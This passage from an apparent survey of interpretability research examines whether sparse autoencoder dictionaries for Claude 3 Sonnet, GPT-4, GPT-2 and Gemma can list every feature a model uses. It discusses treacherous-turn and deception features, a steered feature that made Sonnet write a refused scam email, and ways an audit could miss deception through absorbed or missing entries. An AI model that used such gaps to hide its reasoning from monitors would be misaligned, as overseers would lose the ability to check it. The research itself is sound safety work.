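These are toy networks, and nobody can count every circuit in a language model. The 13-head and 26-head circuits in GPT-2 small still show that very different circuits can score well on faithfulness, although completeness helps to distinguish them. There is a similar question about whether a list of features is unique.

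Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a model. I expect uniqueness to matter more for safety, because two explanations that match on every tested input may differ on an untested one.

### Shared standards

Researchers have begun to agree on common tests. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, covers indirect objects and arithmetic, which researchers had already studied extensively, and two less-studied kinds of multiple-choice question. Some of its test data is private so that nobody can tune a method to it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. Entrants submitted circuits of several sizes, and the organizers scored the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so a team couldn't report only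 the size that made its method look best. Combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

The benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but its circuit scores measure only part of an explanation, because entrants could submit an importance score for each component without working out what any component does. A separate track tests whether researchers can locate a given concept in the activations and change the model's behavior by intervening on it. Barez and colleagues propose a broader framework for judging interpretability claims, with five evaluation dimensions and a protocol that combines them.

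Well-known circuits are also becoming less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5, when asked, described the indirect-object circuit, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. An agent that reports this circuit may be repeating it from its training data, so a convincing test needs a behavior whose explanation nobody has published.

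## Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Unlike circuit research, which looks for the parts of a model responsible for a chosen behavior, dictionary learning starts from the model's activations. It became the main way researchers tried to build the list of features that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published in October 2023, decomposed the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into features. Many of these had clear meanings, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. But a one-layer model captures only shallow information about the world, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model.

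In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues built feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in March of that year. OpenAI published a dictionary for GPT-4 about two weeks later. These two projects produced most of the evidence about how long a complete list of features would be.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several of those layers produce together should be complete there. A feature that later layers help to produce would still be incomplete.

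They trained dictionaries of three sizes.

| Entries | Dead entries | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

An entry counted as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Some dead entries may only be rare, since an entry that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually be counted as dead too. Most dead entries probably do nothing, and the researchers expected better training to reduce their number.

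In each dictionary, fewer than 300 entries were active on the average token, and those entries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is reconstruction error.

The researchers chose the size and training time of the largest dictionary by extrapolating from smaller ones. The training loss fell smoothly as they used more computation, but they could not confirm that a lower loss means a better list of features, because nobody knows the model's true features. For the same reason, nobody can say how much reconstruction error is worth accepting for a sparser description.

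### Whether the entries match their labels

One entry in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge, in several languages and in images, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. It activates more weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers set the entry to ten times its maximum value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

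Another entry responds to errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other invalid operations. Forcing it high on correct code made Sonnet produce an error message, and forcing it to a large negative value on faulty code made Sonnet give the output the code would have produced without the bug. These tests are good evidence that the entry is involved in how Sonnet handles errors, though the researchers suspect that many other entries represent particular kinds of error.

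They picked these examples because each was easy to interpret. For a fairer comparison, they took 100 random entries and 100 random neurons and had Claude 3 Opus write an explanation of each and use it to predict further activations. The predictions were significantly better for the entries than for the neurons.

These tests mostly measure specificity, which means that the concept is present whenever the entry is active. A safety check also needs what Templeton and colleagues call sensitivity, which means that the entry is active whenever the concept is present. Otherwise, the model could be representing deception while the entry labeled "deception" is inactive. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

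The dictionaries contained entries relevant to someone checking for dangerous mechanisms, including entries for biological weapons, scam emails, flattery, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Setting the scam email entry to a high value made Sonnet write a scam email that it normally refused to write. The researchers warned against reading much into the mere existence of such entries and were more interested in when they become active. A larger dictionary may also lose some of them. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* counted 22 safety-relevant entries in the smallest dictionary and found related entries in the largest for only seven of them.

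### Which concepts had an entry

Templeton and colleagues tested completeness with concepts that they knew Sonnet had learned. For each one they did the following:

1. They gave Sonnet a short prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five entries most active on the last token.
2. They had Sonnet write an explanation of what each entry responds to.
3. A person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the entry responds to.

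Sonnet could name all 32 London boroughs and dozens of streets in many of them. But the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs, so roughly 13 were missing.

The test could err in either direction. It would miss an entry that ranked sixth by activation. But the judges were also fairly generous, and an entry for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would barely have counted as an entry for Feynman. These errors probably don't explain the result, because the same procedure found more concepts in the larger dictionaries, as expected if the smaller ones lacked them.

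A dictionary with no entry for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other entries. For example, an entry for places in New York State and another for large cities that are not capitals would together identify New York City. This may be enough to reconstruct the activations, but it is a problem for enumerative safety, because someone searching the list for New York City would not find it. A dangerous concept could be missing from the list in the same way, with the model representing it through several harmless-looking entries.

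Whether a concept had an entry depended closely on how often it occurred in text. The dictionaries almost always had entries for frequently mentioned chemical elements and usually lacked them for obscure ones. The researchers measured this for elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each category. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in data similar to the dictionary's training data. This method overcounts concepts like "lead" whose names have other meanings.

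For each dictionary there was a frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have an entry. If A is the number of live entries, this frequency was consistently a little below

1 / A

When the researchers rescaled the results by A, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The smallest dictionary therefore had an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in a million tokens, and the largest had an even chance of including one that occurs about once in 12 million.

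### The cost of catching a concept ten times rarer

A concept that occurs once in 120 million tokens is ten times rarer than those the largest dictionary has an even chance of including. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about 120 million live entries to have an even chance of including it. If 35% of its entries were live, as in the largest dictionary, it would need about 340 million entries in total.

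Even that is probably optimistic, because the share of live entries fell as the dictionaries grew. Between the second and third dictionaries, the total number of entries rose eightfold, but the number of live entries rose only about 4.3-fold. If this trend continued, a dictionary with ten times as many live entries would need about 27 times as many entries in total, or roughly 900 million.

The training data would also have to grow. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, a concept ten times rarer requires ten times as much text. Training compute is proportional to the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps. Ten times as many entries and ten times as much text would therefore take 100 times as much compute, before allowing for extra dead entries. Learning a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about 7,000 times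 as much compute.

A concept at the threshold frequency still has only an even chance of being included. If 1,000 concepts occur at exactly that frequency, about 500 will be missing, along with most concepts that are much rarer.

Researchers may be able to avoid much of this computation by choosing the dictionary's training data. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argued that an autoencoder finds the features of whatever dataset it is trained on, and gave the example of one trained only on chess. If so, researchers looking for features related to biological weapons could train a dictionary on text about biology, where the relevant concepts are much more common. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether this would work as well as the arithmetic suggests, because their dictionaries' training data closely resembled Sonnet's own. They therefore could not separate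 the effect of how often the dictionary had seen a concept from the effect of how often Sonnet had. Choosing the data also requires knowing what to look for, but researchers wanted a complete list partly to reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, and no way to tell whether they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, even in the one layer they studied. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet did. They concluded that this was untenable and that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. One idea was to borrow the mixture-of-experts design, so that each token uses only part of the dictionary. Another was to learn rare features from fewer examples.

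### OpenAI's 16 million entries for GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, made training more efficient by replacing the penalty on feature strengths with a rule that keeps the k strongest entries on each token and sets the rest to zero. The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every active entry, an effect called shrinkage. Keeping the top k avoids shrinkage and lets researchers choose the sparsity directly.

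They also greatly reduced the share of dead entries, which reached 90% in some of their tests without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead entries to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the 16 million entries in their largest dictionary were dead, so it had more live entries than Anthropic's 34-million-entry dictionary. At that rate, a dictionary with 120 million live entries would need only about 130 million in total.

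They trained this dictionary on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a point about five-sixths of the way through the model. Each text was only 64 tokens long, which they acknowledged may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behavior to appear.

Their measurements also gave two reasons to doubt that larger dictionaries would eventually capture everything. With k held fixed, a larger language model needed a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error, so each new generation of models makes the task harder. And the error appeared to have a floor. For n entries with k active, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance in GPT-4's activations as

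exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part shrinks as the dictionary size n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. With 32 active entries out of 16 million, the formula gives about 10% for the first part and 20% for the second. A dictionary ten times as large would reduce the first part to about 7%. Allowing 128 active entries lowers the second part only to about 18%. The formula describes the dictionaries that OpenAI trained, so applying it to much larger ones is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues suggested that the second part might come from structure that a sparse dictionary can't represent, or from noise.

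Gao and colleagues also wrote that a large fraction of randomly chosen feature activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. They warned that explanations can look better than they are. In earlier OpenAI research, one feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly because it covered every case where the feature was active, even though it also covered many where the feature was inactive. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their entries become more specific.

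To measure how much of a model the explanations capture, the researchers replaced the dictionary entries' actual strengths with strengths predicted from simple explanations, which were short patterns of words with wildcards. With these substitutions, GPT-2 small, the model with the indirect-object circuit, predicted text better than a method based only on pairs of adjacent words. That is a weak baseline, but the test is useful because a dictionary scores worse both for what it leaves out and for what its readers misunderstand.

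### How 98.2% can mean a tenth of the compute

A direct way to test a dictionary is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction, let the rest of the model run, and see how much worse it predicts text. Researchers often report the result as the share of the loss recovered:

100% × (1 − (L_dictionary − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model))

L_model is the loss of the unaltered model, L_dictionary is its loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% by this measure. But with the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

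Both figures measure the same damage. Setting the whole residual stream to zero halfway through a model destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so L_zero is very high and almost any dictionary scores well against it. If a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.19 with the dictionary and to 12.5 with zeros, the dictionary has recovered 98.2% of the loss. But improving the loss of a good model takes a lot of computation, and a model trained with a tenth of the computation might well have a loss of about 2.2.

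Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued that people outside the field often miss this. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but papers usually report both on the same linear scale. He guessed that most dictionaries leave a model performing as if it had been trained with 1% to 10% of its original computation, and OpenAI's result was the best he knew of. That figure is for a dictionary at a single point in the model. To trace a circuit through dictionary features, researchers may have to insert dictionaries at many layers, and the losses in performance could add up.

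Gao largely agreed, and said that measuring recovery relative to zeros gives misleadingly large numbers. He said reconstruction is only half of what matters, and that researchers should also ask whether each entry has an explanation that is necessary and sufficient for it to be active. Without that second test, a perfect score is easy to get, because the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations exactly but leave the original problem unsolved.

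Arthur Conmy, who had used the older measure mainly for continuity with Anthropic's papers, pointed out that the newer one requires data on a series of smaller models to convert a loss into an amount of compute. He also objected at first that the results would not be comparable between different parts of a model, but withdrew this after Gao replied. Conmy's team decided to publish the raw losses so that anyone could convert them.

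The 10% figure doesn't measure the share of GPT-4's features that the dictionary contains or the share of the model's behavior that it explains. Bushnaq noted that a dictionary could miss most of a model's features and still raise the loss only slightly, because much of the text a model predicts follows common, simple patterns. The loss could also rise because the autoencoder inaccurately reconstructs features that the dictionary does contain. Researchers had to examine the autoencoder's error to tell missing features from inaccurate reconstruction.

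### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of 329 publicly available dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They asked how much of the error one could predict from the original activations with a linear formula. If h is the vector of activations and ĥ the reconstruction, they split the error into

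h − ĥ = Mh + r

where M is the matrix that gives the best prediction and r is what remains. They call Mh the linear error and r the nonlinear error.

A missing feature should show up in the linear part of the error. For example, the smallest Claude dictionary had no earthquake entries near its San Francisco feature, while the two larger ones did. If Sonnet represents earthquakes as a direction, h has a component along that direction whenever the topic comes up. The small dictionary leaves this component out of ĥ, so it ends up in the error, where a linear formula can recover it. An error that no linear formula can predict is less likely to consist of missing features.

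About half of the error was typically linear, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The total size of the error was easier to predict, and a linear formula usually accounted for 70% to 95% of its variation from token to token.

As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity, even across dictionaries that differed in size by orders of magnitude. In other layers it fell a little. Large and small dictionaries also had their largest errors on the same tokens. These results fit the floor that Gao and colleagues found and suggest that adding entries reduces only one of the two kinds of error.

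Several experiments supported the distinction. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features. Restoring either kind of error improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error, so the nonlinear part also matters for those predictions.

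They then tried to reduce the nonlinear error. A more powerful method of choosing which entries to activate lowered the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Dictionaries for the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream did better, each predicting 4–14% of the nonlinear error, but most of that error remains unexplained.

"Dark matter" can also refer to very rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) cites Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn's July 2024 note, *The dark matter of neural networks?*, for the possibility that activations contain an extraordinary number of such features. These would hardly affect the reconstruction error. A million features that each occur once in a billion tokens would add only 0.001 active features to the average token, while an autoencoder like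 Anthropic's may use nearly 300. If all features were about equally strong, the missing million would account for about one part in 300,000 of the activations.

A dictionary could therefore explain 99.9% of the variance and still lack most of the model's features, or contain every feature and still have a large error if it reconstructed some of them badly. This makes variance explained a poor measure of progress toward a complete list. The frequency test that Templeton and colleagues used is better, but it works only for concepts that somebody thinks to try.

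### Curved families of features

A larger dictionary may also waste entries. It often splits a broad feature into narrower ones, and Michaud and colleagues examined a more extreme case in which one feature takes up an enormous number of entries.

Some features seem to need several dimensions, although the standard picture treats each feature as a single direction. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such shapes feature manifolds. An autoencoder could describe a circle with a few entries that act as coordinates, or cover it with many narrow entries, each active on a short arc. The second method activates fewer entries at once, so it can reduce the training loss, but the extra entries don't add new features to the list.

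Michaud and colleagues treated training as a budget problem. The dictionary has N entries, of which nᵢ go to feature i. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and contributes a loss Lᵢ that depends on how many entries it gets. Training then minimizes

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

If every feature is a single direction, one entry is enough for each, and the best dictionary of N entries covers the N most common features. But if a common feature is a manifold, the loss on it may keep falling slowly as it gets more entries. Another entry for that manifold can then reduce the total loss by more than a first entry for a rare feature.

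The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on each feature is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would discover only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single common manifold was enough to cause this shortfall, and a dictionary with 100 million entries discovered only 3 million features.

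Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in real models. They estimated from the Gemma dictionaries that α might be 0.5 to 0.7, and in experiments with hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. Those values would be cause for concern. But a feature in a real model probably varies in strength as well as in position on the manifold. When they added this variation to their artificial data, the autoencoders stopped improving after about two entries per dimension. They say this is probably the strongest argument against the concern. They also looked for large groups of nearly identical entries in a Gemma dictionary and found few, most of them apparently left over from training.

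The Claude dictionaries are also mildly reassuring. The threshold frequency fell about as fast as the number of live entries rose, as one would expect if most new entries represented new concepts. This result covers only a twelvefold range and concepts with one-word names, so it is weak evidence about a dictionary of a billion entries.

### Dictionaries since 2024

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark reduced the damage from inserting a dictionary without changing the dictionary itself. They trained a small correction to the language model's weights so that the model could make better use of the reconstruction. IAIFI, an AI and physics institute to which Tegmark belongs, reports that this removed 30–55% of the loss in performance. A model can therefore perform much better with a dictionary while the list of features remains just as incomplete.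 The dictionary also then applies to the adapted model, so a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to deploy that version.

Other methods learn features across several layers at once, to capture those that no single layer contains. These methods have become important for tracing how a model handles a particular prompt. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list dead and duplicate entries among the failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that absorb one another and dictionaries that change with the random starting point of training. The last two raise the possibility that there is no definite set of features to find, in which case a search for every feature could not end, even with more computation.

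## Whether a model has one correct list of features

A complete list of features can exist only if there is a fact about what belongs on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a list would need to be complete, unique (no different list does equally well) and atomic (no entry is a combination of simpler ones). They call a list with all three properties canonical.

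Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers either compare dictionaries trained on the same model or test the method on artificial data whose features they chose.

### Entries that split

Feature splitting is when some entries in a dictionary divide into narrower ones as researchers train a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an early example from *Towards Monosemanticity*. A small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

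Splitting can also occur within a single dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B with separate entries for tokens that start with "l" and tokens that start with "L". A classifier that used both entries recognized the letter much better than one that used either alone.

This kind of splitting makes a list longer but need not hide anything, since a reader who checks both entries has checked the letter. Splitting is more of a problem when the general entry disappears. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation entry that splits into entries for commas, periods and question marks. If the model uses the general category, the list no longer has an entry for it.

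Splitting also has no obvious end. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that, in the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every example in its training data. Such a dictionary would reconstruct those examples very well, but its size would depend on how much text the researchers had used.

### How "short" stops starting with S

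Chanin and colleagues found a less visible problem, which they named absorption. A general entry appears to track a concept but fails to fire on some instances of it because a more specific entry fires instead.

Their main example is an entry for tokens that start with S, in a dictionary of about 16,000 entries for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both false alarms and misses, was 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. The entry fired on most of these tokens but not on "short", although the model could spell that word correctly. An entry for variants of "short" fired instead.

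To find out where the model was getting the first letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best predicts whether a token starts with S. The "short" entry pointed along this direction only about a fifth as much as the main entry did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry, ablating it no longer had this effect.

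The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions s and w, each of length 1, and that both are present at strength 1. A dictionary with one entry for each has to activate both, at a cost of

1 + 1 = 2

A dictionary can instead give its "short" entry the direction s + w. Scaled to length 1, this direction needs a strength of √2 to give the same reconstruction, so the penalty is only about 1.41. The general entry must then stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would count the S twice. Absorption therefore lowers the training loss whenever a specific feature always occurs together with a general one.

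Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside another, present in 25%. The entry for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it appeared to cover.

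Absorption is a failure of what Templeton and colleagues call sensitivity, and it would make an audit that relies on the list less reliable. If an entry for tax fraud has absorbed the deception direction, an auditor who watches only the entry labeled "deception" will miss deception in tax cases. The auditor would have to find every specific entry that had absorbed part of the concept, and the labels might not show which entries those are.

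The researchers found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They measured it only on first letters, where the right answer is easy to establish. Their measure is conservative because it counts a case only if the main entries don't activate at all and one other entry has by far the largest effect. On the same task, linear probes identified letters better than any dictionary did. A probe may therefore be the better tool for a concept that someone has already thought of, but it requires labeled examples, so it can't reveal an unknown danger.

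Entries can also fail to activate when they should even when no feature is a special case of another. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) attributes one such failure to the combination of features stored as opposite directions, like the pairs in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and an encoder that passes only positive values.

### Red triangles and days of the week

The sparsity penalty can also merge independent features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can represent a red triangle by activating "red" and "triangle". A dictionary with nine entries can have a separate entry for each combination and activate only "red triangle". Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the nine-entry dictionary activates half as many entries, so the penalty favors it. With ten colors and ten shapes, a dictionary of combinations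 would need 100 entries instead of 20.

The six-entry list may not be the correct one. If every input has one color and one shape, the activations alone do not show whether the network treats "red" as a unit, because that depends on what later layers do. If later layers respond the same way to red things of every shape, "red" is a sensible unit, but if they have a special response to red triangles, "red triangle" may also be a unit.

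The days of the week, which language models represent as points around a circle, raise a similar question. Joshua Engels, Isaac Liao and colleagues found the circle in 2024 in a group of dictionary entries for GPT-2, as Leask and colleagues describe. If d is the number of the day, an idealized version puts the days at the points

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, any pair of perpendicular axes in the circle's plane describes it equally well, and no axis has a meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder can only add positive amounts of each direction in its list, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane. It could also use seven, one for each day. The list of seven is the easiest to read, but it doesn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, which the model might use to work out what day comes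 next.

For features like this, there is a fact about which plane the model uses but not about which entries should describe it.

### Stitching and meta-dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries are complete and atomic. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

The researchers test completeness by stitching, which means adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the new entry adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The researchers can then remove the old entries that resemble the new one and keep the new one in their place.

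Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they sorted entries by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Entries in the larger dictionary with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller one tended to reduce the smaller one's error when added to it. For the GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 entries, 657 of the larger dictionary's entries (about 43%) fell below this threshold. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where this entry was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

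The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. Many of the other entries in the larger dictionaries were new versions of entries in the smaller ones. Some of these resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that larger dictionaries combine entries as well as split them.

To test whether entries are atomic, the researchers trained a second dictionary on the entries of the first. This meta-dictionary breaks each of the 49,152 entries into about four simpler directions, drawn from a set of 2,304.

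The decompositions often made sense. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The entry for the Android operating system combined mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a test on 1,000 entries, GPT-4o mini received descriptions of the simpler directions, and the task was to pick the matching entry out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

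These results are good evidence that many entries are partly composed of others. They don't show that the entries contain nothing else, because the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the entries' directions. Part of the remaining 45% could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The simpler directions also closely resembled entries in an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so they may be no more fundamental than the entries in any other small dictionary. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a canonical list, though they did not test dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

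### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers generated from a seed. If there is one correct list of features and the method finds it, a different seed should give the same features in a different order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

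They paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. The two dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries each, shared only 30% of their entries. The two for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,768 entries each, shared 42%.

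Many of the unshared entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. But a clear meaning is weak evidence that the model uses an entry, because researchers have also found plausible explanations for entries in dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights.

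Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of entries unique to one of them. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. That is about 11,500 entries per dictionary, so pooling all nine would give more than 100,000 entries that only one run had found. The trend suggested that some entries would remain unique to one run even with more seeds.

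The amount of agreement depends on the method. Longer training increased it, while more active entries and larger dictionaries reduced it. The effect of dictionary size is the opposite of what one would expect if larger dictionaries were approaching a single complete list. Autoencoders that use the older penalty on feature strengths agreed more than those that keep only the top k entries, and earlier studies with small dictionaries of the older type found more than 90% of their features in common.

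Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less pessimistic account. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each for one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most entries were not close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Removing random groups of stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing groups of unstable ones. The researchers made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable entries fire less often. Unstable entries also tended to have more superficial meanings, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable ones.

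The unstable entries differed between runs but occupied similar subspaces, or sets of dimensions. This would be expected for features like the weekday circle, where different runs can produce different axes for the same plane. But the shared subspace was large enough to contain many different lists. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the activation space, or more than 450 dimensions in GPT-2.

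Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more repeatable dictionary by collecting stable entries from many runs, with little loss of reconstruction quality. This makes the list less arbitrary. The discarded entries have little effect on average text, but treating them as harmless would be risky, because a mechanism that acts only on a rare trigger would also have little effect on average text.

### What the disagreement shows

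If two dictionaries disagree, either the model has no single correct list of features or the method has failed to find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training, where different starting points lead to different solutions that no small change can improve.

Experiments with artificial data show that this kind of failure can occur even when a correct list exists. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with known features. None recovered the full list, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. None merged features the way theory predicts for absorption either, because training does not necessarily reach the solution the theory describes.

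Seed dependence is therefore strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as the correct list, but weaker evidence that no such list exists. The weekday circle is more direct evidence against a unique list of directions, because many sets of directions describe it equally well and better training would not settle which set to use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that no general theorem shows that the features a dictionary recovers are unique and complete.

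### Different maps of the same model

One reply is that a model doesn't need a single correct list, just as a hiker and a pilot can use maps at different scales without either map being wrong. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

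This is a good defense of dictionaries as practical tools. If an entry reliably helps someone steer a model or detect a topic, it doesn't matter that another run would have divided the topic differently.

Comparing feature lists to maps helps less with universal claims. Some of these claims don't depend on the choice of map or list. "There is no lake in this valley" should be true on every accurate map, and the claim that removing a whole subspace leaves a certain output unchanged doesn't depend on which axes describe the subspace. But enumerative safety involves reading and judging each entry in a list, so the result can change with the list. One list might have an entry for hiding information from a user, while another represents the same thing through entries for secrecy and conversation. The claim "no entry is for hiding information from a user" would then be false of the first list and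 true of the second, though both describe the same model.

### Choosing the shortest description

Another reply is that the best list is the one that gives the shortest description of the model. This principle, called minimum description length, counts the bits needed to store the list plus the bits needed to describe each input with it. A long list of narrow entries is better than a shorter list only if it saves more bits in describing the inputs than it adds in storage.

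The example of colors and shapes shows how this differs from sparsity. If all nine combinations are equally common, naming one of nine entries takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Naming one of three colors and one of three shapes takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits, which is the same number. The six-entry list itself takes fewer bits to store, so its total description is shorter, even though the nine-entry list has a lower sparsity penalty.

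That result assumes a code that allows only one color and one shape per input. A simpler code that allows any two of the six entries needs log₂ 15, or about 3.91, bits per input. The nine-entry list needs about 0.74 fewer bits per input than this simpler code, but its three extra entries add 18,432 bits if each entry is a direction with 768 numbers of 8 bits each. The nine-entry list therefore gives the shorter total description after about 25,000 inputs. The best list depends on the code and the amount of data.

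Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty about what should be described. Sparse autoencoders are used to find short descriptions of activations, but researchers want to understand the computation that produces them. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the field lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a part of that computation is.

Even a good measure might be unsuitable for a safety check. Suppose an entry takes 6,144 bits to store and saves 100 bits each time its feature occurs. If the feature occurred 50 times in the data, the entry would save only 5,000 bits, so the shortest list would omit it, however dangerous the feature was. Description length could give researchers a principled way to choose a useful list, but the shortest list need not include everything a universal claim has to cover.

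### Decomposing the weights

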